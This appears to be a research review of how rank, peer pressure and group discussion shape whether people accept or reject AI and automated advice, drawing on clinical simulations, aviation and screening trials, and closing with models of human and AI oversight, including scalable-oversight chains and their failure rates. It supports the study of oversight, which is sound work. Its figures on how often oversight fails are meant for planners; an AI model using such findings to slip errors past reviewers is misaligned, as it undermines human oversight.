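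The researchers wrote all of the AI's recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust in the tool. The doctors believed the AI was real, had done well on past records, and had not yet been tested on new patients.

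Doctors stopped the unsafe advice in 83 percent of cases and the safe advice in 29 percent. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92 percent if it includes cases where doctors did not stop the advice but asked for a senior's opinion. In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare the 92 percent with the 29 percent, but the 29 percent leaves out requests for a senior's opinion. Doctors made such requests after 36 percent of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice must be between 36 and 65 percent.

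If safe advice counts as right and unsafe advice as wrong, the doctors accepted 71 percent of right recommendations and 17 percent of wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.5, and their acceptance threshold (c) was about +0.2, a slight lean toward rejecting. Sensitivity would probably be lower if the errors were less extreme. The threshold is hard to interpret because a doctor who stopped a safe dose may have had a good reason to prefer another one. No one knows the ideal doses for sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely.

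Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI's screen 37 percent more often after unsafe advice appeared than after safe advice. They did not look more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. They may have recognised the unsafe doses as implausible straight away, which would be much harder with a subtle error.

### Asking a senior for help

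Contact with a superior can put pressure on a junior, but it can also spare a junior who is unsure about the AI's advice from deciding alone. In this experiment, juniors (doctors with less than five years in intensive care) used this option much more than seniors did.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a second opinion | 70% | 28% |
| Stopped unsafe advice | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped unsafe advice or asked for a second opinion | 94% | 91% |

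Juniors and seniors did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice, whether or not requests for help are counted as stops. But juniors asked for help with about 70 percent of the unsafe recommendations they failed to stop, compared with about half for seniors.

Unsafe advice also prompted more requests for help. Doctors wanted help in 40 percent of cases before they saw the AI's recommendation, 57 percent after seeing an unsafe one, and 36 percent after seeing a safe one. The difference between 40 and 36 percent was not significant. The doctors whose doses moved most toward the unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked, so the requests seem to have come largely from doctors who needed help.

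To a senior, a request is only weak evidence that the AI is wrong, because requests were about 1.6 times (57/36) as likely after unsafe advice as after safe advice. If one recommendation in ten is unsafe, a request raises the chance that the current one is unsafe from 10 percent to only about 15 percent. A senior who knows this would have to examine the patient before taking a side.

The doctors only said whether they wanted help, so the 92 percent figure is correct only if a senior would always have rejected the unsafe advice. If the seniors they called rejected it as often as the seniors in the experiment did, the total would be about 90 percent. That second figure could be too low, because a senior who knows that a colleague has doubts may look more carefully.

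Asking for help also had no downside. A real junior may have to wake a consultant at three in the morning and admit being unsure about advice the hospital paid for. The surgeon's effect on the medical students suggests that a consultant who reacts badly to such calls will get fewer of them. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might use some AI tools only when a senior is available, but this would help only if juniors feel free to ask.

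### A nurse who argues with the doctor

In one of the two unsafe cases, the doctor decided whether to stop the advice, and the nurse then argued for the opposite choice. The nurse had three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind.

If the doctor had decided to stop the advice, the nurse argued for following it. The nurse pointed out that the AI had seen thousands more patients than they had, and asked what use new technology was if the hospital didn't make the most of it. Finally, the nurse warned how exposed they would be if something went wrong and the family learned that they had gone against the AI. If the doctor had decided to let the advice through, the nurse suggested that the AI might never have seen a patient like this one, that perhaps nobody really understood how it worked, and that the family might blame them for following a computer.

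The nurse changed the minds of two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, who went from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. That is 5 percent, but with so few doctors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 17 percent. Festor and colleagues report an interval of 87 to 103 percent for the share of doctors who did not change their minds. The upper end exceeds 100 percent because the formula works badly when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

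The 5 percent also combines two kinds of pressure. If doctors stopped the unsafe advice as often in these cases as in the others, about 32 had stopped it and then heard the nurse argue for following the AI, while about six had let it through and heard the nurse argue against it. Two of the 32 changed their minds, which is about 6 percent, with a range of roughly 2 to 20 percent. None of the six or so changed theirs, although the nurse was right in those cases. With so few doctors, the true success rate of such warnings could still be as high as 46 percent.

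Both doctors who changed their minds were juniors, but this is weak evidence that juniors are easier to persuade. About half of the doctors were juniors, so if juniors and seniors were equally easy to persuade, both who changed their minds would be juniors roughly a quarter of the time.

Doctors may have had good reason to ignore the nurse, whose arguments contained nothing about the patient. The peers in Lu and colleagues' experiments had at least judged the same film review. The nurse might have persuaded more of the doctors who had missed the problem by saying that the patient's heart valves were leaking and that more vasopressor could be dangerous. The doctors had also just stated their decision aloud, which could have made it harder for them to back down.

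Most importantly, no superior took part. The experiment measured pressure from nurses, who usually rank below doctors, so its low success rate is weak evidence of what would happen if a consultant used the same lines. The trial with the surgeon suggests that pressure from above can be much stronger, but it tested students instead of qualified doctors and did not involve an AI. It would therefore be a mistake to use 5 percent in a safety estimate as the general effect of other people.

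### Carrying an alert up the hierarchy

A nurse may also deliver the AI's recommendation. In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University's health system began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. Elish and Watkins studied its introduction in *Repairing Innovation*. Rapid response nurses received the alerts and called the emergency physicians, who decided what to do. The physician was therefore the reviewer and heard the AI's recommendation from someone of lower rank.

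Nurses who passed the AI's warnings to doctors reversed the usual flow of advice, and PS News (2023) describes this challenge to the power dynamics between doctors and nurses as a major issue. Some physicians responded with indifference or suspicion. One nurse, Sarro, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The nurses had not seen the patients, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the research, so they could not add bedside observations that might have convinced a doctor.

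The tool faced obstacles besides rank. According to the same summary, managers saw the emergency department as the main place to diagnose sepsis, while the physicians there did not consider it a priority and complained that the tool limited their professional discretion. Some of them might have resisted the alerts just as much if a senior doctor had called.

The nurses found ways around the resistance. They learned the physicians' schedules and, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, asked how the physicians were doing to gauge their moods. They also drew on their own clinical expertise. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* adds that they sometimes discussed several patients in one call so that they would not seem to be interrupting repeatedly. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", and it took an emotional toll on the nurses.

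These tactics probably affect acceptance in different ways. A call at a quiet moment makes a physician more receptive whether the alert is right or wrong, so it mainly lowers the acceptance threshold. A nurse who uses clinical knowledge to relate the alert to the patient's records could help the physician judge whether it is right, which would improve sensitivity. But if nurses hold a warning until a better moment, or until they have a second patient to discuss, they can delay treatment for a condition that needs it early.

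Fieldwork is valuable for discovering what to test, because few experimenters would have thought to vary the time of a phone call or the mood of the person answering it. But it cannot measure how many more alerts the physicians accepted because of the nurses' efforts, which would require a comparison with physicians who received the same alerts directly.

### When a superior backs the alert

A case from Nevada includes pressure from a superior, which the intensive-care simulation lacked. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room immediately,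 check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were working poorly, and Hart warned that the fluids could overwhelm her system and end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to give them anyway because of the AI's alert. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

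Under the earlier inequality, the charge nurse's order gave Hart more to lose by objecting but did not make the alert more likely to be right, because the charge nurse was relying on the alert. The AI may not have been wrong to flag possible sepsis, since the woman could have had it. The protocol then turned the flag into a standard treatment that was risky for her. Hart objected to the treatment, so a study that scored only the alert's accuracy would miss what went wrong.

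The physician's rank may have settled the argument as much as Hart's reasoning did. If no physician had been within earshot, Hart might have given in, another nurse might have given the fluids, or the charge nurse might have looked at the catheter and agreed with Hart. A single case can't show which was most likely.

The account also comes mainly from Hart. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, but that it sees AI as supporting its staff's judgment, not replacing it. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces the 2026 article, describes the alert in its title for the event as "purportedly" generated by AI.

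The public also hears about only some cases like this. Reporters are more likely to hear from a nurse who resisted a bad order than from one who followed a good alert, and a nurse who followed a bad alert may never learn that it was bad. Collecting more such stories would show more ways rank can matter, but it would not show how often rank does matter.

### A climb advisory over Lake Constance

Rank can also lead people to reject automated advice that is correct. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

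Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense, but it gives advice that a crew must accept or reject. When two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The first officer, in a rear seat, said that the system was telling them to climb. A senior pilot in front answered that the controller was guiding them down. The first officer asked, "Descend?", and the crew continued down.

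The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advice to descend. According to Learmount, the controller then repeated the instruction to the Tupolev, which may have confirmed its crew's decision. The Tupolev's crew also ignored a later TCAS advisory to climb faster.

The first officer voiced the correct advice as a report and then as a question, much like the students who read oxygen levels aloud to the struggling physician. Despite this resemblance, the BFU investigators did not list rank in the cockpit among the causes. They cited the controller's late and mistaken instruction, the crew's decision to follow it against the TCAS advice, incomplete and partly contradictory rules about TCAS, and the practice, tolerated for years, of leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested. A crew of equals with the same unclear rules might also have obeyed the controller.

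Clearer rules could make rank matter less in such a dispute. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, holds that TCAS advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. A first officer who knows that the captain accepts this rule only has to remind the captain of it, rather than win an argument in a few seconds.

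The same kind of rule would have been dangerous in Henderson, where the protocol already gave the alert priority. TCAS tracks the other aircraft directly and coordinates with its system, while a controller's information may be late. In the emergency department, the better information was at the bedside, where Hart could see a catheter that the alert had apparently not taken into account. A sepsis protocol could instead let any nurse hold the fluids until a physician has examined the patient, so the outcome would not depend on a physician happening to overhear.

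## What happens when a group must decide together with an AI

A physician who hears a nurse's sepsis alert still decides alone, but juries, admissions committees and many medical panels must settle on one answer. In these groups, acceptance means that the group's decision matches the AI's recommendation, which can happen even if the recommendation convinces no one. Members may give way to a confident colleague or adopt the AI's answer to end an argument.

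### Predicting reoffending alone and in groups

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups who used the same AI. The AI was COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Participants recruited online read short profiles of real defendants from Florida, saw COMPAS's prediction, and judged whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

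Of the 326 participants, 93 decided alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, discussed each case in a chat window, and could not move on until everyone chose the same answer. After practice cases with feedback, each individual or group judged six defendants, with a bonus of 40 cents for every correct decision.

| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
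| Wrong recommendations accepted (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Right recommendations rejected (underreliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Acceptance threshold (c), calculated | −0.20 | −0.59 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The last two rows were calculated by applying the signal detection formulas to the average rates. People working alone followed 63 percent of right recommendations and 53 percent of wrong ones, so d′ = z(0.63) − z(0.53) = 0.332 − 0.075, or about 0.26. For groups, d′ = z(0.76) − z(0.68) = 0.706 − 0.468, or about 0.24. Working in a group made people much more willing to accept the AI's answer, but apparently no better at telling when it was right.

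These values of d′ are approximate. Nobody judged enough defendants to give a reliable individual d′, and averaging the rates of people with different thresholds tends to underestimate sensitivity. The averages are also too imprecise to rule out a real difference of 0.3 in either direction. The evidence for a change in threshold is stronger, because both acceptance rates rose clearly.

Accuracy hardly changed because COMPAS was right only slightly more often than chance on these cases. Groups accepted 13 more of every hundred right recommendations than individuals did, and 15 more of every hundred wrong ones. These increases improve accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 54 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right about 57 percent of the defendants in the pool from which the researchers drew the cases. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, the same acceptance rates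 would have made individuals correct in 61 percent of cases and groups in 72 percent.

The discussion may not fully explain the shift. Each group's chat opened with an automatic message that repeated COMPAS's prediction, so groups saw it twice and individuals only once. The comparison was also not fully random, because Chiang and colleagues first assigned 22 of the 93 individuals to groups, then moved them to the individual condition when no partners were available in time.

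The groups were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants (57 and 59 percent), while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones. Most of the other fairness measures showed no significant difference between groups and individuals. Greater reliance on COMPAS could have made the groups' decisions less fair, because the tool wrongly predicted reoffending for 44 percent of the Black defendants in the experiment who did not reoffend, compared with 11 percent of the white ones.

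### How the AI became a tiebreaker

In the chat logs, some groups never mentioned the AI's recommendation, but many began with it, for example when a member wrote in their first message that they agreed with the machine. Others cited it to support an opinion they had formed from the defendant's record. Some members reposted it during the discussion, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that others may then have felt pressure to agree.

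When members could not agree, groups sometimes followed the AI. In one group, which was judging a 33-year-old charged with stealing a car, one member thought the defendant might reoffend but wasn't sure, and another thought the defendant would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The unsure member agreed to go along with the others.

A short calculation suggests how common this was. Suppose each member, deciding independently, would follow the AI 60 percent of the time. Trios that took a majority vote would then follow it 65 percent of the time, and pairs that tossed a coin when they disagreed would follow it 60 percent of the time. If every group with any disagreement adopted the AI's answer instead, those figures would rise to 94 and 84 percent. For the experiment's mix of pairs and trios, votes and coin tosses would give about 63 percent,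 and always adopting the AI's answer after a disagreement would give about 89 percent. The actual figure was 73 percent, which is what would happen if groups used the AI to settle roughly four in ten disagreements. Members probably agreed more often than independent people would, since they saw the same case. With fewer disagreements, groups would have had to use the AI to settle a larger share of them to reach 73 percent.

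The requirement to agree probably made the tiebreaker more attractive. A group of three voting on a yes-or-no question always has a majority, so a simple vote would have left no tie to break.

Groups could still reject the AI's recommendation when someone had a clear reason. In another chat, a member wrote that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member disagreed with the model because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The others accepted that argument. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the AI when their members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and overrule it when one member feels strongly. Consistent with this, groups that correctly overruled COMPAS rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did so.

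Groups showed little sign of using COMPAS to avoid blame for their mistakes. After seeing the true outcomes, participants divided the credit or responsibility for each decision between themselves, the AI and any teammates. Groups gave the AI more credit for correct decisions than individuals did, after adjusting for the number of parties, but not significantly more responsibility for wrong ones.

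Groups whose members thought differently also relied on the AI less. Before the main experiment, participants had judged a set of defendants without help, which showed how much race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each of them. In 13 groups, even the two most similar members had opposing tendencies. These groups matched COMPAS in 60 percent of cases, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups matched it in 75 percent. The 13 groups were no more accurate, however, and they treated Black and white defendants with identical records less similarly.

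Thirteen groups are too few to show that diversity was the cause. Pairs could also meet the definition of diversity more easily than trios, because a pair qualified if its two members differed, while a trio qualified only if all three members differed from each other. The more diverse groups may therefore have been smaller, with fewer people to persuade before they could overrule the AI.

### Groups that trusted their own answers

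A study using logic puzzles found the opposite pattern. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 puzzles to 22 master's students working alone with a simulated chatbot, and to in-person teams of four working with the same chatbot. The researchers made the chatbot's first nine answers correct to build trust, and six of the next ten wrong, for an overall accuracy of 68 percent.

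Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. Some teams then saw the chatbot's answer before they talked, while others talked and agreed on an answer before they saw it. The individuals' final answers were correct 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for teams that saw the chatbot's answer first and 75 percent for teams that talked first.

Natali and colleagues found that teams were less prone than individuals to automation bias, which they counted only when someone changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Teams and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they kept a wrong first answer after correct advice. Among the teams, those that had talked first were less prone to automation bias but more prone to keeping wrong answers. Agreeing on an answer before seeing the AI's may therefore have made teams less willing to accept its advice without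 making them better at telling whether it was correct.

The paper concludes that talking to peers is still the most powerful way to improve performance, but its error counts do not clearly support this. The teams that talked first had 38 wrong answers when the researchers combined members' private answers, weighted by confidence. They had 32 after a minute of discussion and 19 after seeing the chatbot's answers. Seeing the chatbot's answers removed about twice as many errors in these teams as the discussion did, although more time to talk might have changed that.

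The study is also very small. The paper describes six teams, but its error counts and statistical tests fit seven teams, of which three saw the chatbot's answer first and four talked first. A few unusually able students could account for much of the difference between teams and individuals.

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) studied 128 pairs who planned trips over a chat window. For each of three trips, the pair had to find the cheapest and fastest of ten routes. They answered separately, discussed their answers, saw an AI's suggestion, and then talked until they agreed on a final choice. The AI was right on two of the three trips. Half the pairs received exact information about things like traffic and weather, while the other half received only ranges or probabilities.

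| | Exact information | Uncertain information |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' first answers correct | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs' final answers correct | 91% | 51% |
| Pairs' decisions that agreed with the AI | 65% | 43% |

Following the advice makes a pair correct only when the advice is right, so the averages limit how well or badly pairs could have told right advice from wrong. If the agreement figures describe final answers, pairs with exact information must have followed at least 92 percent of the right suggestions and at most about 11 percent of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of at least 2.6, about ten times the value for groups judging defendants.

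Pairs with uncertain information followed between 45 and 65 percent of the AI's correct suggestions. They would have done better to accept every suggestion, since the AI was right 67 percent of the time and they were right only 51 percent. So groups can also reject too much advice, as these pairs did when they most needed help.

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju credit the AI's advice with improving on the first answers by 7 percentage points when pairs had many details to consider and by 3 when they had few. But the partners had talked before seeing the advice, so some of the gain could have come from that discussion. Nobody planned trips alone with the AI, so it is unclear whether pairs relied on it less than one person would have.

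### When each member knows something different

In the experiments so far, everyone had the same information. Members of real committees often know different things, but they tend to spend their time discussing facts that everyone already knows. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could help. They asked 81 student teams to choose the best of four candidates for an airline pilot job.

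The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each student received only six of the ten facts about each candidate, chosen to make the wrong candidates look better than they were. The students had to share what only they knew to find the best candidate.

One set of teams had three students and no AI. Another had three students and a chatbot, based on the language model GPT-3.5, that had all 40 facts and recommended the right candidate. In the last set, a chatbot replaced the third student. It had only that student's facts and recommended a wrong candidate. Nobody told the students how many of the facts their chatbot had.

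| Team | Followed the chatbot's recommendation | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three students, no chatbot | – | 28% |
| Three students, chatbot with all the facts | 79% | 68% |
| Two students, chatbot with part of the facts | 41% | 29% |

Following the well-informed chatbot meant choosing the best candidate, so the two figures for it should be equal. They differ because 79 percent is 19 of 24 teams, while 68 percent is 19 of all 28. By either figure, teams followed the right recommendation far more often than the wrong one.

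The teams may have been reacting to whether they could confirm the chatbot's facts, rather than showing good judgment. When the chatbot knew everything, at least one student could confirm each fact it gave. When it knew only its own share, some of its facts were new to everyone, and students often took unfamiliar facts as a sign of error. They trusted this chatbot less and questioned it more, even though the new facts were true and the team needed them to find the best candidate.

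Rejecting the chatbot's wrong recommendation therefore did not lead most of these teams to the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, a group that overrules a wrong AI is correct, but these teams still had three other candidates to choose from. Only eight of the 28 teams chose the best candidate, and in each of them at least one student had preferred that candidate before the discussion. So when there are more than two options, teams can have a low rate of overreliance and still decide poorly.

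No student worked alone with either chatbot, so the experiment shows that the well-informed chatbot helped teams, but not that it helped them more than it would have helped an individual. One person could have asked it for all 40 facts and counted them.

### What could explain the different results

Only the experiments on reoffending and logic puzzles compared groups with individuals, and they had opposite results. The other two experiments help narrow down the possible reasons.

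| Study | Task | AI accuracy | When the group saw the AI's answer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Predict reoffending | 57% | At the start | Anonymous chat |
| Natali and colleagues | Logic puzzles | 68% | After private answers, before or after discussion | In person |
| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju | Choose a route | 67% | After private answers and discussion | Chat |
| Zercher and colleagues | Choose a pilot | Always right or always wrong, depending on the team | During the discussion, on request | In person |

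The AI's accuracy is unlikely to explain this. Groups relied more than individuals on COMPAS, which was less accurate than the puzzle chatbot, whereas groups responding sensibly to accuracy would have shown the opposite pattern.

The task is a more likely explanation. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove from a short profile that a defendant will reoffend. In a pilot study without the AI, people were right about only 47.5 percent of the defendants, so a member who argued against COMPAS rarely had a decisive reason. The route-planning results fit this explanation, since pairs judged the AI's advice very well with exact information and much less well without it.

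Timing could also matter. The groups judging defendants saw the AI's answer before committing to their own, while the students solving puzzles had already written theirs down. A written answer is harder to abandon, and members who compare answers will notice when several of them independently disagree with the AI. But the individuals in the puzzle study also wrote down their answers first, so timing alone cannot explain why teams were less prone to automation bias than individuals.

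The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured overreliance differently. Chiang and colleagues used the broader definition, which includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI, and Natali and colleagues used the narrower one. A group could do badly on the broader measure and well on the narrower one if its members shared many mistakes but defended their correct answers.

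The effect of the discussion format is harder to judge. Strangers in a chat window have little reason to prolong an argument, and adopting the AI's answer gets them to the next case sooner. Classmates around a table may be more willing to keep talking. Yet the pairs planning routes also used a chat window, and they rejected most of the wrong advice when their information was exact. They had first spent up to three minutes on questions meant to help them get to know each other, which may have made it easier to disagree.

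### Using disagreement with the AI to call in a second person

Another option is to hide the AI's answer from the people who decide. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a doctor diagnoses a case without seeing the AI's answer. If the doctor and the AI agree, the diagnosis stands. If they disagree, a second doctor diagnoses the case without seeing the AI's answer or talking to the first doctor, and the majority diagnosis stands.

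Suppose each doctor is right with probability m, the AI is right with probability κ, and their errors are independent. The final diagnosis is then right with probability

m² + 2m(1 − m)κ.

The m² term covers cases that both doctors would get right. The rest covers cases that only one of them would get right, where the AI has the deciding vote. If the doctors are right in 70 percent of cases and the AI in 90 percent, the result is 87 percent, slightly worse than the AI alone. If the accuracies are swapped, the result is 94 percent, well above the 86.5 percent calculated earlier for an equally accurate lone reviewer who saw the AI's advice and had a d′ of 1. In both versions, doctor and AI disagree in 34 percent of cases, so 100 cases require 134 readings by doctors instead of 200.

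Cabitza and colleagues compared this arrangement with more familiar ones in four medical tasks. It was the most accurate for knee MRI scans (87 percent), X-rays (89 percent) and endoscopy (85 percent). For electrocardiograms, doctors were most accurate when they saw the AI's answer from the start (82 percent).

The knee MRI experiment varied only whether radiologists saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own, so the researchers presumably calculated the result for the two-doctor arrangement from recorded first answers. In a hospital, a doctor who received only disputed scans would soon realise they were all disputed, and might become more suspicious of every scan. The arrangement prevents the AI and the first doctor from influencing the second, but it also prevents the two doctors from explaining anything to each other.

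### Breast-screening panels

Breast screening offers evidence from real decisions. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden, two radiologists and an AI each read the same mammograms independently. If any of them flagged a possible cancer, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The trial's main analysis found that one radiologist with the AI detected 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

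In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues examined what happened to the flagged cases. Between April 2021 and June 2022, 54,991 women took part, and 5,489 of their examinations went to a discussion.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
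| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2 |

Panels recalled a woman three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged her mammogram as when only the AI had. Yet recalls after an AI-only flag were more than six times as likely to find cancer. When a mammogram had two flags, panels also gave more weight to a second radiologist than to the AI, although a flag from the AI was a much better sign of cancer.

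The panels could have recalled many more of the women flagged only by the AI without the yield falling below that for cases flagged by one radiologist. Recalling 14.2 percent of these women would have meant about 267 recalls instead of 86. Even if none of the extra women had cancer, the yield would have been 7 per 100 recalls, twice that for cases flagged by one radiologist. The panels' high yield alone does not show that they recalled too few women, since they may have picked out the most obvious cancers and left only harmless cases behind.

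Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other. According to AuntMinnie, they also suggest that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that looks at the marked area and sees nothing unusual has a reason to dismiss the flag, even if its members have no prejudice against software. A colleague who flagged the case could also point to what looked wrong and answer questions about it.

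The number of radiologists who had already judged a mammogram normal may matter too. Both had done so when only the AI flagged it, whereas only one had to change their mind when the other radiologist flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar programme, in which the panel consists of the two original readers and a programme director. If the Swedish panels included the original readers, accepting an AI-only flag meant that both had to admit in front of a colleague that they might have missed a cancer.

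The panels' sensitivity cannot be calculated from these figures because most of the women they did not recall had no further tests. Panels dismissed 1,800 flags that only the AI had raised. They were right to be strict if almost none of those women had cancer, but if one in a hundred did, the panels missed 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 they found. The researchers planned to settle this by counting interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

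The trial shows that a group's readiness to accept a recommendation can depend on whether it comes from a person or from software, even when the software has the better record. It doesn't show that discussion made radiologists reject the AI, because it had no comparison in which one radiologist decided alone what to do about each flag. A radiologist deciding alone might have dismissed just as many flags.

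### An AI that argues against the recommendation

If groups rely on an AI to start and end their discussion, they might make better decisions when someone argues against the AI. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites earlier research showing that having a devil's advocate deliberately take the opposing side encourages discussion, but lacks authenticity and can threaten the advocate's acceptance by the group. A chatbot could play this role without risking friendships or a career.

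Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested chatbots that played devil's advocate in group decisions. Some chatbots objected to the AI's recommendation and others to the group's majority opinion, and only some could reply to members. The researchers found evidence that arguing against the AI's recommendation can help groups rely on the AI more appropriately. The chatbots generally did not make the task feel much harder, and participants rated those that could reply as more collaborative.

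An objection that appears every time contains no information about whether a particular recommendation is wrong. It can help members tell wrong recommendations from right ones only if they examine the argument and find it stronger in some cases than in others. Otherwise it just makes them more reluctant to accept any recommendation. In the experiment on reoffending, groups would have been about one percentage point less accurate if they had accepted recommendations at the same rates as individuals. Objections should therefore help most where members can check them, as in a logic puzzle or a route with exact travel times.

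The chatbot's objections should also depend on which mistake the group tends to make. A group that adopts the AI's answer whenever it cannot agree needs to hear the case against the AI. A screening panel that dismisses 95 percent of the cases flagged only by the AI may instead need to hear an argument for recalling the woman before the radiologists agree not to.

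## Modelling oversight with one reviewer and with several

To predict how many bad AI outputs will get past human oversight, a planner needs to estimate the share that people miss. The single-reviewer model treats everyone involved as one person who misses a fixed share, p, regardless of who else is present. If an AI makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 outputs and p is 20 percent, 10 of those mistakes get through.

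### One reviewer with a fixed rate

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses almost the same model to simulate reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. An AI flags 80 percent of detectable errors and a human reviewer corrects 80 percent of those, so together they fix 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of detectable errors. The researchers then varied the reviewer's success rate. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target at a 60 percent success rate and 21 did at 100 percent. When reviewers also did ordinary reviews of other cases, the numbers were 24 and 27.

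*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) is about a person deciding whether to accept a language model's answer. The decision depends only on whether the answer passes a series of checks. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

The paper draws on research into scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer, which may itself be an AI, can supervise a stronger AI system. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculates the probability that oversight succeeds from the capabilities of the overseer and the system it oversees. The calculation also covers chains, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, best known for rating chess players, chains succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a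 debate game but 9.4 percent of the time in a game called Wargames. The overseers in a chain work at different levels, unlike two colleagues checking the same output.

Some models describe the overseer in more detail but include no other people. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the human as a player who chooses when to oversee an AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI overseers, replaces the single rate with sensitivity (d′) and an acceptance threshold (c), and treats calibration as a property of the individual overseer. For human overseers, calibration depends partly on the other people present, since groups judging defendants were more willing than individuals to accept the AI's answer.

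The simple version is useful because anyone can test it, by planting known errors in a reviewer's work and counting how many get through, and because it quickly shows whether the human reviewer matters much. In the Berlin experiments on shared monitoring, people who expected only a team result found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The same drop would lower the SNAP reviewer's detection rate from 80 to 60 percent, the bottom of the simulated range, and would lose at most four jurisdictions. A planner who only wants to know whether the AI is worth buying could reasonably ignore social loafing.

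A fixed rate can account for the effect of other people if it is measured in the real setting. Suppose the invented radiologist misses 10 percent of the tool's errors when alone and 40 percent when the head of department is waiting, which happens for a third of scans. The average is 20 percent, and a hospital that measured it during normal work would predict the total number of misses correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* leaves each application to supply its own rates, so a hospital could use a rate measured this way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch over time, and comparing how often they override the machine with how often it is wrong.

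But the average of 20 percent applies only to the arrangement that produced it. It would be too low for urgent scans if the head comes mainly for those, and it would be out of date once the head stopped coming. A planner who squared it to predict what two radiologists would both miss would also be misled.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

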